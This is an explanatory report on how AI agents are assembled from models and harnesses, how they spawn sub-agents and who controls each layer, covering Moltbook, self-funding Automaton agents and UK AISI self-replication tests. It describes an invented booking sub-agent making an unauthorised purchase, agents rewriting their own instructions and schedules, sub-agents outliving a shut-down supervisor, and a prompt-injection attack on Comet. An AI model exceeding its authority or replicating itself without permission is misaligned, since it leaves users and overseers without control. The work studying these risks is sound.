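# Agents built from other agents and models: how they arise, what they inherit and who answers for them

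## What is an agent built from, and when does one agent derive from another?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by taking actions chosen by a language model, such as searching the web, editing files or paying for something. Chu (2026) writes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a plain model takes one input and returns one output, whereas an agent keeps information, or state, from step to step, makes plans and changes things outside itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes companies that already use agents to process documents, answer customers' questions and write software.

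Companies often offer agents built on models they did not train. Nearly all of the 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rely on one of three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Many agents also start other agents while they work. An agent's behavior therefore has several sources, and different parties control them.

### A model and a harness

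Engineers describe an agent with the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is everything except the model. The formula spread in early 2026 through articles by Trivedy at LangChain, which makes software for building agents. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for coding agents. They found that each had to handle the same seven things: the loop that keeps the agent going, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety and permissions, starting other agents, and letting outsiders add features.

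*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition. It requires a harness to run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, to give the model tools that can perceive and alter something outside the model, and to manage what enters the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The harness must also contain at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions. De Macedo argues for each condition by removing it. Without the loop, for instance, the system answers once and stops, and without the control nobody can tell whether the agent did what it claims to have done.

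The last condition is the debatable one. Reid and colleagues require only the loop. Their looser definition is safer for tracing harm, since a system with tools and no controls can still spend money. They also split the software around the model into a harness, which runs the loop, and a scaffold, which adds tools and memory. Barbaste and colleagues treat the two words as near-synonyms in practice, and "harness" can cover both.

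It is unsettled how much of an agent's ability comes from its model and how much from its harness. One of the eleven systems, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a harness of roughly 100 lines of code, yet its reported results are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. However, the makers supplied those figures themselves and used different models at different dates. Reid and colleagues likewise credit much of the recent progress to training inside the model companies. Evidence for the harness comes from an experiment by Lin and colleagues, cited by Barbaste and colleagues, in which a program repeatedly revised a harness that began with only a command line. The revised harness reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and also worked with models from other families. De Macedo counts the ability to move between models as a normal property of harnesses,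 and stresses that a harness leaves the model unmodified.

### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user types a request, such as one to add a diagram to a project's README file.

1. The harness assembles the prompt. The user's sentence goes at the very end. Ahead of it stand a system message, the definitions of the available tools, a body of general instructions, a text on what the agent may do without asking, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the current folder. Most of these items carry a rank (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order) that tells the model how much weight to give them.
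2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, in this case a command that displays the README file.
3. The harness runs the command. The model cannot run anything itself.
4. The harness adds the request and its result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole, now longer, text back to the model.

The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message for the user without requesting another tool. If the text grows too long for the context window, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear when this happens.

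Codex sends the full history with every request. OpenAI's interface also lets a harness refer back to an earlier response, but Codex does not use that option, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to serve customers who have chosen to have OpenAI retain none of their data. In Codex, the agent's continuity from one call to the next therefore lies in a record that the harness keeps and resends. Two agents on the same model can differ only in what their harnesses supply and allow. A given behaviour may come from the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, or from text in the prompt. Whether the behaviour has any effect depends on ordinary code in the harness and the tools.

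Text and code can also diverge. The Codex prompt describes the sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach. The sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that Codex provides. External tools that a user connects have to enforce their own limits.

### Who sets each part

Four parties are involved in making and using an agent. The model developer trains the model, the agent builder puts a harness around it, the deployer puts the agent into service, and the user gives it tasks. One party may fill several roles. Anthropic both trains Claude and builds Claude Code, and a person who runs an open-source agent at home is both its deployer and its user.

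In a hypothetical case, a travel company builds a booking agent on a hosted model, which another firm runs on its own servers and makes available over the network. That firm is the model developer. The travel company is both the agent builder and the deployer, and its customer, a traveller, is the user.

The weights belong to the model developer. The travel company sends and receives text, but cannot inspect the weights or change them directly.

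The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede any user message, can have several authors besides the agent's builder. In Codex, OpenAI's server controls the content of the top-ranking system message. The general instructions come with the software, and a user can replace them with their own file. In the travel case, the company tells the agent to be polite, compare at least three fares and stay within the customer's budget, but it may never see what the model developer places above those instructions.

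Tools are mainly the builder's choice. The travel company gives its agent a fare search, a hotel search and a way to pay. It does not have to write the loop that runs them. Anthropic's *Agent loop* documents a package that runs the Claude Code loop inside another company's application and lets that company choose the tools, permissions and cost limits.

An agent can write part of its own memory. A Claude Code user can write a file of project rules that the harness loads in every session. Claude also saves its own notes, for example on the user's preferences. When the next session starts, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes, whichever comes first, even if no person has read them.

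The sources differ on who should set an agent's permissions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) addresses the developers who design the agent. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the country's digital ministry (MDDI) presents guidance under which organisations that deploy agents should limit the agents' autonomy and access to tools and data. In Claude Code, the user can switch permission modes with a keystroke, within any policy set by the user's organisation. These layers can coexist, but many users will presumably never change the setting, which leaves the vendor's default in place. In recent versions of Claude Code, the default for interactive terminal sessions is a mode in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user.

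### "Built on" and "created by"

The traveller asks the booking agent for options for a trip to Lisbon. The agent starts three sub-agents, which are agents that a running agent launches, usually to do one part of a task. One looks for flights, one for hotels and one for airport transfers. The flight sub-agent finds a cheap non-refundable fare and buys it.

The traveller had asked only for options, not for this ticket, and the travel company had meant every purchase to wait for the customer's approval. But the booking agent had told its sub-agent to "secure the best fare" and had passed on access to the payment tool.

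Reid and colleagues call this kind of failure an "unsanctioned transaction". An agent exceeds its current authority by committing its side to a binding deal with another organisation, often because the system checked that authority when the work began but not again when the agent acted. Such a deal is also hard to undo. Claude Code can restore a file because it saves a copy before each edit, but it has no such checkpoint for actions on remote systems, such as an airline's sales system.

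In this purchase, the booking agent is *built on* the hosted model. This relation lasts as long as the agent works, since every step of the loop sends a new request to that model. The flight sub-agent was *created by* the booking agent. Creation happens at one moment, when the creator gives the new agent a task, some context and some permissions. According to Reid and colleagues, those permissions should generally be a subset of the creator's own. Once created, the sub-agent can keep running without its creator. Reid and colleagues list a failure in which someone shuts down a supervising agent while its sub-agents carry on unnoticed.

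The booking agent is a primary agent, meaning that a person or company set it up directly rather than another agent creating it. It is still a derived agent in the first sense, because the travel company built it from a model that already had its own habits, weaknesses and safety training. An agent would be underived in both senses only if the person or company that set it up had also trained its model from scratch.

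The ticket's family tree starts with the base model, and a "built on" line connects the booking agent to it. "Created by" lines connect the booking agent to the flight, hotel and transfer sub-agents, each of which also has a "built on" line to the same model. The flight sub-agent therefore has two parents: the base model, which supplied its weights, and the booking agent, which supplied its instructions. Other companies' agents are also built on this model, but they have no "created by" line to anyone in the travel company.

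How far a fault spreads depends on where in this tree it began. If the model tends to complete a purchase whenever a task hints at one, all four agents share the tendency, and so may agents using the same model at companies in other businesses. If the fault came from the word "secure" and the passed-on payment access, it affects only one branch, and the travel company can fix it alone.

The two lines need not lead to the same model. Barbaste and colleagues describe a harness, OpenHands, that can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as interchangeable back ends, so an agent may create a sub-agent that runs on a rival company's model. A request from one agent to another also doesn't always create a new agent. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent. If the specialist already existed, the chatbot has used it but is not its parent. Likewise,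 the travel agent would not be the parent of an airline's own sales agent that it used.

### How much an agent decides alone

Neither relation shows how closely anyone was supervising. To describe that, Feng and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. They define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement.

| Level | User's role | Who plans and acts | What the user can do |
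|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans; the agent helps on request | Direct everything; approve any action the agent suggests |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share the planning and the work | Edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences and expertise | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, often without a way to take over |
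| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential step | Supply passwords, approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

Another scale, by Morris and colleagues, is easily confused with Feng and colleagues' because it uses some of the same words for the machine. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records that a "consultant" on the Morris scale is an AI that a person calls on for advice. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, uses Feng and colleagues' version.

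Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A simple agent that runs unattended has more autonomy than a highly capable one that must consult its user before every action. The travel company could build both a level 2 agent and a level 4 agent from the same model and tools. It intended level 4, with the traveller approving every purchase. Feng and colleagues see two weaknesses in that arrangement even when it works as planned: users who have stopped paying attention approve requests without reading them, and an agent may not recognise which of its actions are consequential.

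Sub-agents add a difficulty because, on Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. The flight sub-agent's user is therefore the booking agent. The sub-agent could have asked the booking agent for approval before paying and received it, as level 4 requires, without the traveller hearing of the ticket. A level describes only the link between an agent and whoever gave it the task, but the traveller's say over the purchase depended on every link down to the sub-agent that paid.

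## How does one agent give rise to others?

The travel company's booking agent started its sub-agents in the middle of a task. This is one of five ways an existing agent can give rise to a new one. Ordered roughly from the most human decision-making to the least, they are configuring a template, copying an agent, letting a running agent start sub-agents, letting an agent rewrite its own instructions, and letting an agent set up another agent that outlasts the task.

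### Five routes

A template can be a short text file. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a Claude Code sub-agent named code-improver, which suggests improvements to a program. Its file contains a name, a description of when to use it, a list of three read-only tools, a choice of model and a two-sentence system prompt. Only the name and description are required. If the file omits the rest, the new agent normally gets the model of whichever agent starts it and every tool that sub-agents may use.

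People can copy an agent's template file or a running agent. A team can share a template through its code repository or in a plugin, a package that other people install. For security, Claude Code ignores a plugin template's permission mode, its connections to external tools and the scripts it runs around each action. These settings take effect again if a user copies the file into a personal folder, so identical text can produce agents with different powers. Copying a running agent also duplicates its conversation. Barbaste and colleagues describe an open-source harness, Pi, that stores each session as a tree, so a user can return to any point and branch off. The branch recovers the conversation but not the files as they were then.

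With sub-agents, the person might choose only the task. Anthropic warns developers that Claude decides on its own when to start sub-agents and how many to start. *AgentSpawn* (Costa, 2026) proposes a numerical rule instead. The harness combines five measurements, such as how many files need coordinated changes and how full the context window is, into a weighted score between 0 and 1, and starts a specialist when the score exceeds 0.7. Costa reports that this design completed more tasks than fixed teams of agents, but also writes that the weights "would be learned" in a full implementation, so the results are provisional at best.

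An agent can also turn itself into a different one. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, keeps an agent's character, public identity and memory in separate text files. The agent loads these files each time it starts and can edit them, so it may follow instructions tomorrow that it wrote today. How much control a person has over such changes depends on the harness. Google's Gemini CLI extracts reusable skills from old sessions but keeps them in an inbox until the user accepts them. Codex has a background agent that consolidates memories from past sessions without asking for approval.

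Finally, an agent can write a template for a new one. A user can ask Claude to create an agent called code-improver, for example, and Claude will write the file. If Claude saves it in the user's personal folder, the new agent is available in every project on that computer. In Anthropic's walkthrough, the user checks the file, but Claude Code normally loads it within seconds, whether or not anyone has checked it. The ordering of the routes is loose here, because someone who specifies a permanent agent in detail decides more than someone whose session starts dozens of sub-agents unseen.

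### One sub-agent call in Claude Code

Suppose a programmer is using Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus model and asks for code-improver to look over a project.

1. Claude requests a tool named Agent, much as it would request a file search. The request contains the name of the sub-agent and a prompt that Claude has written. The user's own message goes only to Claude, even when the user picks the sub-agent by name.
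2. The harness opens a new context window. It inserts code-improver's system prompt, details such as the current folder, the prompt from Claude, the user's project rules and a snapshot of the state of the code. It leaves out the earlier conversation, the files Claude has already read, Claude's saved notes and the system prompt of the main agent.
3. The harness selects a model. A choice that Claude made in the request comes first, then the template's, then a general setting on the user's machine, and last the model of the parent. Code-improver runs on Sonnet, as its template specifies, unless Claude asked for something else.
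4. The harness works out the tools. It starts with the parent's, then removes several that no ordinary sub-agent may have, including the one for asking the user a question. It removes more if the sub-agent runs in the background, as most do by default. The template cuts the rest down to reading and searching files.
5. The harness sets the permission mode, which determines which actions need approval. If the template names none, the sub-agent takes the main session's mode.
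6. Code-improver runs its own loop until it has a final report. Only that report returns to Claude. The harness first scans it for text that imitates system messages, and adds a header stating that any instructions or approvals in it carry no authority from the user.

According to Anthropic, the prompt in the first step is the only content the parent itself passes on. If the traveller had mentioned a budget to a booking agent that ran on such a harness, the flight sub-agent would not have learned of it unless the booking agent repeated it or someone had put it in the standing rules. A "fork" is a sub-agent that avoids this loss by starting with the parent's whole conversation, system prompt, tools and model. Claude can start forks without being asked, but a fork cannot start further forks.

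A sub-agent does not always run with the permissions its template specifies. When the main session is in the mode where a classifier reviews actions, the sub-agent runs in that mode too, and the harness ignores any mode set in the template. An author who wants a more restricted sub-agent then has to withhold tools instead. If a background sub-agent asks to do something and the user allows it for the rest of the session, the main agent gets that permission too.

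A template can even connect the sub-agent to an external tool server that the main conversation cannot use. Reid and colleagues advise that a creator should generally hand down a subset of its own permissions, but Claude Code does not guarantee this and leaves the choice to the template's author. Approval is more tightly restricted. No message from another agent counts as the user's answer to a permission request, so a booking agent on Claude Code could not have approved the flight sub-agent's payment on the traveller's behalf. That protection works only if the payment triggers a permission request.

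### How other harnesses do it

Nine of the eleven harnesses in the source-code study by Barbaste and colleagues can start other agents, though Pi needs an add-on to do so. The exceptions are Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent. The table compares six of the nine. Its information on Claude Code comes from Anthropic's documentation, and the rest comes from the study.

| Harness | What the new agent knows at first | Tools and permissions | Default limits |
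|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Its task, its own system prompt and project rules; a fork gets the whole conversation | The parent's tools minus a short list; the template can remove or add some | Three layers; 20 sub-agents at once |
| Codex | All of the parent's history, the last few turns or none of it | The parent's sandbox and command policy; tools inherited, then filtered | Tracks depth; agents run in parallel |
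| Hermes | A goal, with no history | Only tools the parent has, minus six | One layer; three at once |
| OpenCode | A task in a new session | The parent's prohibitions carry over, its allowances do not | One layer; unlimited if the user allows nesting |
| Mistral Vibe | A task, with a separate message history | Only profiles marked for sub-agents, currently one for exploring code | One layer; one at a time |
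| Pi (add-on) | A task, in a separate process | Those listed in the agent's file | No depth count; four at once, eight tasks at most |

Hermes enforces the subset rule in code by giving a child only the tools that appear in both its own list and its parent's. It also stops ordinary children from starting further agents, contacting the user, writing to memory or scheduling later work. OpenCode passes on only the parent's prohibitions, so a child must obey them but is not limited to the parent's list of tools.

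Codex gives the finest control over what a child agent knows. When it copies the parent's history, it keeps the instructions, the user's messages and the final answers but drops the tool calls and reasoning in between, so the child can see the parent's conclusions without the evidence for them.

Barbaste and colleagues find that so many separately developed harnesses have a parent agent that hands work to children that they describe the pattern as convergent evolution. Some of the resemblance probably comes from borrowing, though. Their study reports that Codex adopted the vocabulary of Claude Code's extension system word for word, and that the writers of a Hermes prompt noted they had modelled it on OpenClaw's.

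### How quickly the numbers grow

Suppose a main agent starts four sub-agents, each of those starts four more, and so on for three layers. The total from one request is

$$1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 \text{ agents.}$$

If every agent starts *b* others and the tree goes *d* layers below the main agent, the total is $(b^{d+1}-1)/(b-1)$. The total grows quickly with depth. When each agent starts four others, two layers give 21 agents, three give 85 and four give 341. In the three-layer tree, about three-quarters of the agents are in the bottom layer, where each agent's task is the user's request after three rewritings.

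Not all harnesses start counting layers at the same level. Costa also recommends a limit of three levels and four children at a time, but counts the parent as a level, which gives 21 agents. With four children per agent, Claude Code's default depth would allow 85.

Claude Code does not limit the total number of sub-agents in a session, but it will not start another while 20 are running, so a full tree of 85 cannot run all at once. A sub-agent waiting for its own children has not finished, so it presumably counts toward the 20. If so, the first two layers, with 4 and 16 members, reach the limit, and the 64 at the bottom can start only as others finish. But users can raise the limit, one high-effort setting turns it off, and a finished sub-agent that resumes work is not checked against it.

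Whether a tree like this appears depends on how readily the model delegates. Anthropic writes that Claude Opus 5 starts sub-agents more readily than earlier models did. Claude Code's standard prompt for that model includes an instruction not to start them unless asked. Anthropic still advises developers to set limits on depth, number and spending, because the instruction only steers the model, while the harness enforces the limits. Other features are designed to start many agents. Codex can start one sub-agent for each row of a spreadsheet, so the number of agents may depend on the length of a file that nobody has opened. Claude Code can also run a script that coordinates hundreds of agents.

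### Agents that run with nobody present

All of these trees begin with a request. An agent can also start work at a scheduled time, in response to an event, or when its harness wakes it at regular intervals to check for work. Software developers call the last of these a heartbeat.

OpenClaw uses both events and a heartbeat. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, began it in November 2025 as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. He first named it ClawdBot and renamed it twice in January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026, *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*). OpenClaw runs continuously on its user's computer and works with models from several companies. It connects to at least 15 messaging services, and a message on any of them can prompt it to act.

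OpenClaw's heartbeat goes off every 30 minutes by default, and the agent then works through a checklist in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. A person installs OpenClaw and may write the first checklist, but need not be there when the agent carries it out. Since the agent can edit its own files, it can also add a task to the checklist, even one it was asked to do only once, and repeat it at each heartbeat with no new request from anyone. This may be why some harnesses restrict scheduling by temporary sub-agents. Hermes blocks it, and in Claude Code, forks are the only sub-agents that can use the tool for setting their own wake-up time.

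### Did the behaviour on Moltbook emerge?

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a social network where AI agents can post and people can only read. Within 72 hours it claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Agents posted about consciousness, formed communities and traded in cryptocurrency, and several early papers described social structures that had emerged among them. The word "emerged" explains something only if it means that the behaviour came from the agents' interactions with one another, rather than from their instructions, their models or the people who set them up.

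*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains how an OpenClaw agent joins Moltbook. A person installs the Moltbook skill, a file of directions for using the site, and confirms ownership by email and with a post on X. The skill directs the agent to add an item to its heartbeat checklist, which has it download a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it. That file contained steps such as checking the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post. Moltbook's operators could therefore change the routine of many thousands of agents they had not built by editing that one file.

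To measure the effect of such edits, Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. They recovered 41 archived copies of the instruction files and compared activity before and after six changes. They concluded that firm rules and explicit checklist steps changed behaviour at once, while general encouragement had no effect.

Their figures support this less well than they suggest, because no group of agents kept the old instructions for comparison. After the site capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, the average number of first-day actions fell from 32.91 to 3.96. But 3.57 of those were posts, so agents averaged less than one comment each when the cap allowed 20. Something besides the cap must have reduced commenting. Likewise, cryptocurrency posts in the largest community fell by 83% after the instructions banned them there, but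 their share of that community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so its other posts fell almost as steeply.

The last change, around 1 March, added an instruction not to post just because time had passed. Daily posts then halved, but the data cover only four days after the change, and agents had already been leaving the site for weeks. The new file also made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, but authors' participation in their own threads fell slightly, from 13.1% to 12.7%.

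A match between a detail of the text and a detail of the behaviour is more convincing. Every example post in the 41 archived copies was addressed to a community named "general", one of 5,400, and that community received 63.4% of all posts. Human set-up also played a part, since almost two-thirds of the posts in "general" were automated attempts to create cryptocurrency tokens.

Some traits stayed the same through all six changes, including a flattering tone and the agents' habit of describing themselves as helpful AI assistants. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these traits to the models. That is plausible, but they infer it by ruling out other explanations. Only 1.5% of the agents named their model in their profiles, so the study could not compare agents built on different models.

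Estimates of how many people owned the agents on Moltbook conflict. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million registered agents, according to Weidener and colleagues, and one researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, nearly all with exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. The two counts cover different sets of accounts, and one person can have several X accounts. The median linked account had no followers, and 71% had neither a picture nor a description. Such accounts could belong to newcomers, or to people who created them in bulk to pass the ownership check. Either way, a new Moltbook account is weak evidence of a new agent.

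Lewis offers the best evidence against the view that people were behind everything. She uses posts from the first twelve days with timestamps finer than a second to identify three agents whose machine signatures, she argues, rule out a person typing for them. The agents described their own architecture and suggested ways of checking memories and skills, borrowing from the chains of transmission in Islamic hadith scholarship. This evidence shows that people did not write those posts, but people could still have had a hand in the agents' character files or choice of model, and Lewis herself traces the borrowed ideas to the models' weights or to users' prompts.

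The agents also interacted little, which left less room for behaviour to emerge from interaction. Only 3.3% of links between pairs of agents went both ways, against 22% to 60% on human platforms. In 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply, and about 65% of comments had no argumentative connection with the post above them. Other researchers reported communities organised by theme and replies that enforced norms. Weidener and colleagues, who propose their own research platform to remedy Moltbook's faults, point out that neither Moltbook's nor OpenClaw's design documents specify such behaviour. However, a language model trained on human forums could produce a scolding reply without any society of agents. Instructions, models and set-up account for most of what these studies describe, though the exact share of each is unknown.

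### Agents that fund new agents

People still brought the agents to Moltbook. In early 2026, Conway Research released Automaton, an open-source agent, with the stated aim of removing that step. Its makers say each automaton has a cryptocurrency wallet, pays for its own computing and stops running when the money runs out. They say a successful one can rent another server, fund a new wallet, write the starting instructions for a "child" and leave it to run independently. The child would be a lasting, derived agent created by another agent.

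Most of this is ordinary automation. A program can rent a server and transfer funds, so there is little reason to doubt that one agent can launch another. The stronger claim is that such agents earn enough to cover their own costs and use the proceeds to launch more agents. For this we have only the makers' word. Establishing it would take financial accounts, not just working code. The accounts would have to cover more than one generation of agents and show income from willing customers separately from the founder's own money.

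Wallet activity on Moltbook falls short of such proof. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 different Ethereum addresses in posts there, of which 3,529 had confirmed transactions. A posted address does not show whether an agent or its owner controls the wallet, or whether the agent has earned anything.

### Tests of self-replication

An automaton's child runs on a server that its parent has paid for. Safety researchers use "self-replication" for a more worrying case, in which an agent copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without permission. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides this into component abilities, including obtaining money, computing power and a model's weights, and staying in operation afterwards.

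*RepliBench*, which the institute published in April 2025, reported that leading models managed many of the components in test environments but had difficulty passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported that the best models of that year had a 60% success rate on its self-replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023. It also said that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

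The caveat matters because an agent that can do each part separately may still fail at the whole. If a plan had five stages and an agent had an independent 60% chance of passing each, it would complete all five in about 8% of attempts. Real defenders might also notice and intervene, although an agent that can easily retry does not need a high success rate. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the 60% is not an upper limit for models in use now.

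## How many agents depend on how few models?

Every agent, however it arises, depends on a model. A builder can use a hosted model or download an open-weight one, which anyone may run and modify. Three companies supply most of the hosted models used in well-known agent products. Among open-weight language models, Alibaba's Qwen family has become the most common starting point for new versions. Figures for how many agents run on these models are much weaker.

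### How the Index chose 30 agents

Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge and eight colleagues compiled *The 2025 AI Agent Index* from public information. They used language models with web search to find 95 candidates, then screened them. An agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals by making at least three tool calls on its own, change things outside itself and handle loosely worded tasks. It also needed one sign of influence, such as 10,000 searches, or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It had to be public, general-purpose and usable without programming skills.

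Of the 30 products that passed, 12 are chat applications, 13 are enterprise platforms on which companies set up agents to automate their work, and five operate a browser, phone or computer. For each product, the team filled in 45 fields, such as the models it uses and the approvals it requires, and a second person checked every entry. The team did not test the agents. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but the team received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. An empty field therefore means that the team found nothing published, and the company may still have done the work.

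### Three model families, and the exceptions

Nearly all the agents from outside China rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Five of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in China, and Chinese developers run their own models. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* therefore limits the headline finding to non-Chinese agents.

At least nine more of the 30 are OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's own products, such as Codex and Claude Code, and these naturally run on their makers' models. That leaves at most 16 products whose builders depend on another company's model. The selection rules also favoured the big developers, because a high valuation or membership of an industry safety body was enough to count as influence.

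Nine enterprise platforms let customers choose between model providers. This helps a customer whose provider raises prices or has an outage, provided someone has checked that the agent works on the alternative model. Having a choice does little to widen the range of models in use if customers mostly choose among the same three families. Staufer points out that a fault in one model could spread to hundreds of agents, but also that evaluators have fewer models to examine.

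### Supervised during set-up, unsupervised afterwards

On Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, chat assistants mostly operate at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Enterprise agents operate at level 1 or 2 while an employee sets them up, usually by arranging triggers, actions and limits on a visual canvas, but often run at levels 3 to 5 once in service. On six of the platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and n8n, an event such as a new email can start the agent, which then runs without human involvement.

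Suppose the travel company builds a refund agent this way. An employee checks each step during set-up, using a few sample complaints. After that, every new complaint triggers the agent, even at night and even if the samples included nothing like it. The employee therefore does this checking before the difficult cases arrive.

Level 5 still includes an observer who can switch the agent off, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* records no documented way to stop a running agent for four products: HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx, n8n and Alibaba's MobileAgent. On some other enterprise platforms, the customer can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment. The team rated the most capable version that a customer could readily configure, so the levels show what a platform allows, not how most customers use it.

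### Who controls the model, the harness and the deployment

Three products from the Index divide control in different ways.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI's own | From outside suppliers | OpenAI's, selected automatically |
| Harness | OpenAI | Perplexity | HubSpot; customers fill in templates |
| Where it acts | A virtual computer that OpenAI hosts | Websites, through Perplexity's browser | Mainly the customer's databases and internal tools |
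| Autonomy | Levels 2–4 | Levels 4–5 | Levels 1–3 in set-up, level 5 in service |
| Approval | Required for sensitive steps such as checkout | None once a task has started | On by default, but automatically triggered agents can run without it |
| Published safety tests of the agent | A system card | None found | A penetration test, without method or results |

If ChatGPT Agent bought something without authority, OpenAI could retrain the model, change the harness or restrict the virtual computer. Perplexity could change its browser, but would need a supplier's help to change a model. A fault in Breeze could lie with OpenAI, HubSpot or the business that filled in the template. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of its templates, and the business cannot inspect the model. None of the three vendors has much control over outside websites and tools.

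Breeze is arguably safer than its level 5 rating suggests, because its agents work mostly on internal records. Comet operates with high autonomy on the open web. In 2025, security researchers showed that Comet could follow text on a malicious webpage as a command, an attack known as prompt injection.

### Why a model's safety report does not cover the agent

Developers report their safety tests in documents called system cards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* counts four agents with their own card: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. Of the index's 240 safety fields, 135 were empty.

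Even four may be too high a count. The Index's case study of ChatGPT Agent mentions only two agents with dedicated cards, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The full entry for Claude Code cites the card for the model Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on agentic misuse. The difference between the two counts presumably depends on whether a section like that qualifies as a report on the agent.

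A model test measures how the model responds to the prompts and tools the testers gave it. The model behind the unwanted Lisbon ticket could have passed every such test, because the purchase came from the booking agent's instruction and the payment access it passed on. The model developer could not have tested that combination, because it did not exist until the travel company built its product. The University of Cambridge quotes Staufer as saying that planning, tools, memory and policies produce much of the behaviour that matters for safety, and that few developers publish tests of them.

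A model's report is still useful to an agent builder. If it shows that the model often obeys instructions hidden in web pages, the builder knows to expect the same problem in a browser agent built on it. A good test result is less informative, since the builder's own harness may give the model tools and instructions that the testers never tried.

### Family trees of open-weight models

Anyone can publish a modified version of an open-weight model, and Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing such models, lets uploaders tag the parent model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these tags to draw family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. A child model may be a fine-tune (trained further), a quantization (stored with less precise weights to save memory), an adapter (a small set of added weights) or a merge of several models.

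IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants. Eighteen were made directly from it, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantization. Only two of those 18, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, yet the tree reached five generations.

Some lineages on the platform run to nearly 40 generations, but most fine-tuning stops after one step. Laufer and colleagues count 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child and 40,922 chains from a grandparent to a grandchild. They excluded merges, so each child has one parent, and about four in five fine-tunes therefore came directly from a model with no recorded fine-tuning parent.

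Laufer and colleagues also report that related models resemble one another, and that siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. They measured this on tags and documentation, so the result does not show that models inherit behaviour. A parent's model card, the page that describes a model, is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording marks them as automatically generated. A builder who picks a late descendant will therefore often know less about it than about the original. Licences tend to become more permissive, sometimes in apparent conflict with the parent's terms.

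The trees also understate dependence because they include only the links that uploaders recorded and treat two sizes of the same Qwen release as unrelated. A parent tag also doesn't cover everything that went into training. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) uses published documentation to trace dependencies further back, and finds 409 upstream artifacts behind Olmo 3 Instruct, an open model from Allen AI, and 465 behind Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super. Some are web-scraping and filtering steps, and others belong to pipelines in which models judged synthetic training data. Both totals are lower bounds because they exclude undocumented ancestors.

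### Qwen's share

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share for Meta's models fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Alibaba's release of Qwen3.5 that February may have inflated the 69% figure, but Qwen's share had been at least 40% since May 2025. The report excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that merely repackage a model to run on a personal computer.

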